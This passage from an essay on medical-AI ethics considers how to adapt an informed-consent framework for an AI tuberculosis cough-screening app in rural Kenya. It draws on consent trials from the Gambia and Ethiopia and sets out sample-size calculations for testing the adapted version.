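The main weakness is that each version was used in only one district, so any other difference between the districts could have affected the results. A third of the women tested in the adapted group were farmers, compared with 5% in the other group, and farmers tended to score higher. The researchers also tested only women who came back. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 82% against 20%, but they could explain some of the smaller gaps.

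Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues (2015), in *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia*, ran a stronger test because they individually randomised 311 adults who were joining a malaria treatment trial. About three-quarters had no formal education. Half watched a film in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof, in which the trial's staff acted out what would happen. The others heard a fieldworker interpret the English information sheet. The median score for understanding was 64% with the film and 40% without it, and the film group remembered more throughout the next four weeks. The film took 19 minutes and the fieldworker's explanation took 30 to 35, though the questions afterwards took about half an hour.

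In later discussion groups, most people who had heard the talk thought it morally wrong to leave a study early, while most who had seen the film said they were free to leave. A researcher who met only the first group might have concluded that Gambians don't value the right to withdraw. The film also explained a side effect, dark urine, so clearly that one man compared the urine to *wonjo*, a dark red hibiscus drink. Some people found the film repetitive or preferred to talk face to face, and women scored lower than men.

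Both trials concerned consent to research rather than to care, and neither involved AI. They measured understanding well but refusal only indirectly, and did not test whether health improved. No trial appears to have compared an adapted briefing on medical AI with the original. The case for adapting IAC rests on good evidence that adaptation can improve understanding and the assumption that this also holds for medical AI.

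### IAC in a Kenyan village

Okolo and González Amador's Kenyan scenario doesn't specify how the tuberculosis app works, but it could analyse the sound of people's coughs. *Prospective field deployment of Swaasa® AI for community-based screening of tuberculosis* reports that two health centres in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh used such a tool in 2026. Everyone gave electronic consent before the assessment, and the centres referred people at higher risk for further tests. Patients in the Kenyan scenario own at most a basic phone, so consent tapped on the health worker's screen would be weak evidence that they understood what they were agreeing to.

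The table shows one way to adapt IAC and the reason for each change. The reasons matter later because a change that makes up for a shortage should end when the shortage ends.

| Step | Original IAC | Kenyan version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | Interviews with villagers, then an open meeting with the chief's permission | Culture |
| Who speaks | The practitioner | A trained local helper briefs the queue; the health worker asks each person alone | Resources for the helper; culture for the private question |
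| Language | Not specified | Recording in the local language, with pictures | Culture for the language; resources for the recording, since schooling is short |
| What patients hear | Purpose, functions, data collection, storage, access and reuse | What the app does, its mistakes, what happens next and how to refuse; the rest on request | Resources |
| What the worker asks | Twelve questions, then consent | One question to check understanding, then yes or no | Resources |
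| Delivery of results | Not covered | Flagged people choose how to hear and who else may know | Culture, and the cost of phones |
| Refusal | An equivalent without AI | Questions about symptoms, and a sputum test if needed | Resources |
| Reuse of data | Separate consent during the same procedure | No reuse unless the person agrees at a later visit | Resources |
| Control of data | The patient's own access and choices | The same, plus a local committee that can refuse new uses | Neither; group harms occur everywhere |

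In the Kenyan version, the chief's role is to let the team hold a meeting, and nobody gives the chief a list of who agreed. In *Effect of community health education on mothers' knowledge of obstetric danger signs*, a trial in southern Ethiopia, researchers also asked community leaders first and then each participant.

The helper could play a recording like this to the people waiting:

"This phone has a computer program that listens to coughs to look for tuberculosis. It misses some people who are ill, and most people it picks out don't have tuberculosis. If it picks you out, we'll ask you to spit in a cup, and the clinic will test that. You can say no. Then I'll ask about your health instead, and you'll get every other service as usual. Nobody will tell the chief or your family what you chose. Nobody will use your recording to build other programs unless you agree later."

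The Kenyan recording lasts about a minute. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a similar short briefing, with a plain-language summary of the tool's limits, a check that the patient has understood and a way to opt out. But that briefing opens by telling patients that AI "will assist your clinician", which would mislead people in a village with no clinician. The Kenyan recording should say who is responsible, perhaps by naming the clinic and a person there who takes complaints.

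The content of a briefing should also depend on the tool. According to *Acceptability of artificial intelligence for cervical cancer screening in Dschang, Cameroon*, women there largely accepted an AI tool that examines images of the cervix, provided the images stayed confidential. A briefing for them should start by explaining where the images go and who sees them. For a cough recording, that explanation can probably wait until someone asks, but the preparatory interviews might show otherwise.

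To check understanding, the health worker asks each person what will happen if the app flags them, and explains that point again if the answer is wrong. She no longer asks for the twelve ratings. Instead, a researcher from outside the programme later collects them from a sample of villagers, including people who refused. Villagers may be franker with the researcher than with the health worker. Only people the app flags need to say which phone is safe to call or whether a relative should hear the result, so most people in the queue skip that conversation.

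Testing people who refuse a cough app can be inexpensive. If a health worker screens 10,000 people a year, 3% refuse, and a third of those have symptoms that call for a sputum test, 100 people would need the test. At a hypothetical $10 each, that would cost $1,000 a year. People also lose less by refusing a cough app than by refusing X-ray software, because the app, like a health worker's questions, mostly finds people who already cough. The health worker should still tell them if the app finds more cases than the questions do.

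The data need both individual consent and oversight by the committee. The clinic keeps each recording in Kenya, as the law there generally requires, and asks about reuse when the person returns. In *Whole genome sequencing of M. tuberculosis for disease control in high-burden settings*, the protocol for a trial in Madagascar, routine screening similarly goes ahead first, and researchers ask for consent to genetic sequencing only after a diagnosis. Patients who refuse get the same care. The committee deals with harms to whole groups, such as the sale of district risk scores to employers. It should include former tuberculosis patients, women and people from smaller clans, and the developer's contract should make the committee's refusals binding.

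### What stays fixed

Some parts of IAC should stay the same wherever clinics use it:

- The patient learns that software is involved, that it can be wrong and what its result will lead to.
- She gives her own answer in private, and nobody can turn her no into a yes.
- Refusing doesn't cost her any other care.
- Agreeing to be screened does not mean agreeing to the reuse of her data.

The fixed parts of this list protect things that some people outside the West already value, though a critic could say the list puts Western norms back in the middle, as SCREM does. The women in Lahore who deleted chats and the Kenyan mothers who avoided fieldworkers were already protecting their privacy and their right to refuse, at some risk, and the fixed parts make this safer for them. The fixed parts also leave room for people who prefer to rely on their families, since a patient can have the health worker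 deal with her son, as long as she asks for this herself.

The list doesn't satisfy someone like Ruiping Fan, who thinks relatives should share authority without waiting for the patient to invite them. This is worth resisting in screening for practical as well as moral reasons. Relatives who want to help the patient can still do so after she has spoken, but if they have already answered for her, she may have no safe way to object.

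Someone also has to decide who may change the parts of a framework that aren't fixed. Addissie and colleagues revised a consent form that an ethics committee had already approved, and argued that they didn't need fresh approval because they had only added to it. They suggest that researchers may need some freedom to make such adjustments. An ethics committee could safely allow this by approving the fixed parts along with a list of what staff may change, such as examples, local terms and the order of topics.

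### How to test it

A trial should compare the adapted IAC with the original in many villages, so that no single village can decide the result. Comparing people who live in the same district and speak the same language also avoids most of the problem of measurement equivalence. Suppose 45% of people understand the essentials after the original briefing, and the team hopes for 65%. Addissie and colleagues used a standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

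*n* = [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] × 7.85 / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. For shares of 0.45 and 0.65, *n* is 94. Because neighbours tend to answer alike, a trial with 30 people per village and an intraclass correlation of 0.05 needs 2.45 times as many people, about 230 per group, or eight villages for each version.

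Effects on health are far harder to measure. Suppose the better briefing raised the share of people with tuberculosis who start treatment from 80% to 90%. By the same formula, detecting that increase would take 197 people with the disease in each group. If 0.5% of those screened have it, the team must screen almost 40,000 people per group, before adjusting for clustering by village. A small charity could therefore test within months whether people understand the briefing better, but only a large screening programme could find out whether adaptation saves lives.

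The team should not treat a lower refusal rate as success. In Ethiopia, fewer women refused the adapted version. But *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* cites a 1998 review of consent research in which consent rates tended to be lower when people had more information and more time. A rise in refusals could mean that people now feel free to say no, or that the recording frightened them. Interviewers from outside the programme should therefore ask people who accepted and people who refused what they understood, whether they felt pressure and whether they would make the same choice again. They should also ask whether anyone learned a result against the patient's wishes, which standard consent questionnaires tend to miss.

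The trial could also test the labels in the table by giving some villages the changes marked as cultural, others extra staff and sputum tests, others both, and the rest neither. If the extra staff and tests alone made the original IAC work well, most of its failure in Kenya would have come from shortages of staff and tests. If patients still misunderstood or felt unable to refuse, the cultural changes would matter more than the extra resources.

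### Ethics-washing, cost and a patchwork of rules

Adaptation can easily become *ethics-washing*, critics' term for ethical language that hides a lack of real change. A company could hold one village meeting, mention Ubuntu in its brochure and use the chief's approval as a reason to skip individual consent. Participants in Baka and colleagues' interviews already complained of oversight by checklist. The framework's fixed parts limit the damage, because no local ceremony can replace the patient's private answer on consent. Publishing the committee's decisions would also help. A committee that has changed or refused nothing in three years of meetings may have had nothing to object to, but it deserves a closer look.

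The cost objection holds for small projects. If the preparatory interviews and the recording cost $20,000, a programme that screened 200,000 people would pay 10 cents per person, but a pilot with 300 people would pay $67 per person. Funders of short pilots could avoid this by sharing recordings and interview findings, although a recording in Dholuo is little use to a team working in Turkana. They could also fund fewer pilots, which Odero and colleagues would welcome.

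Developers who dislike the rules in one place may go to another. In the interviews, a participant from Mexico described companies that get approval abroad to "buy credibility" at home, or simply launch because no authority can stop them. Another participant spent six or seven months getting a single agency to discuss AI. If every district could rewrite the whole framework, a developer could start wherever the protections were weakest and then cite that launch as a precedent.

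This is a strong argument against local control over the fixed parts but a weak one against local versions of everything else, because a company gains little by seeking out a district with different examples in its recording. National regulators could set the fixed parts as a minimum and refuse to accept foreign approval as proof that a tool works on their own patients. Local variation can also burden honest developers, and several of those interviewed already found ethics committees slow and overcautious. A regulator could reduce that burden by accepting one technical file for the whole country, so that developers have to repeat only the recording, the interviews and the committee stage in each new district.
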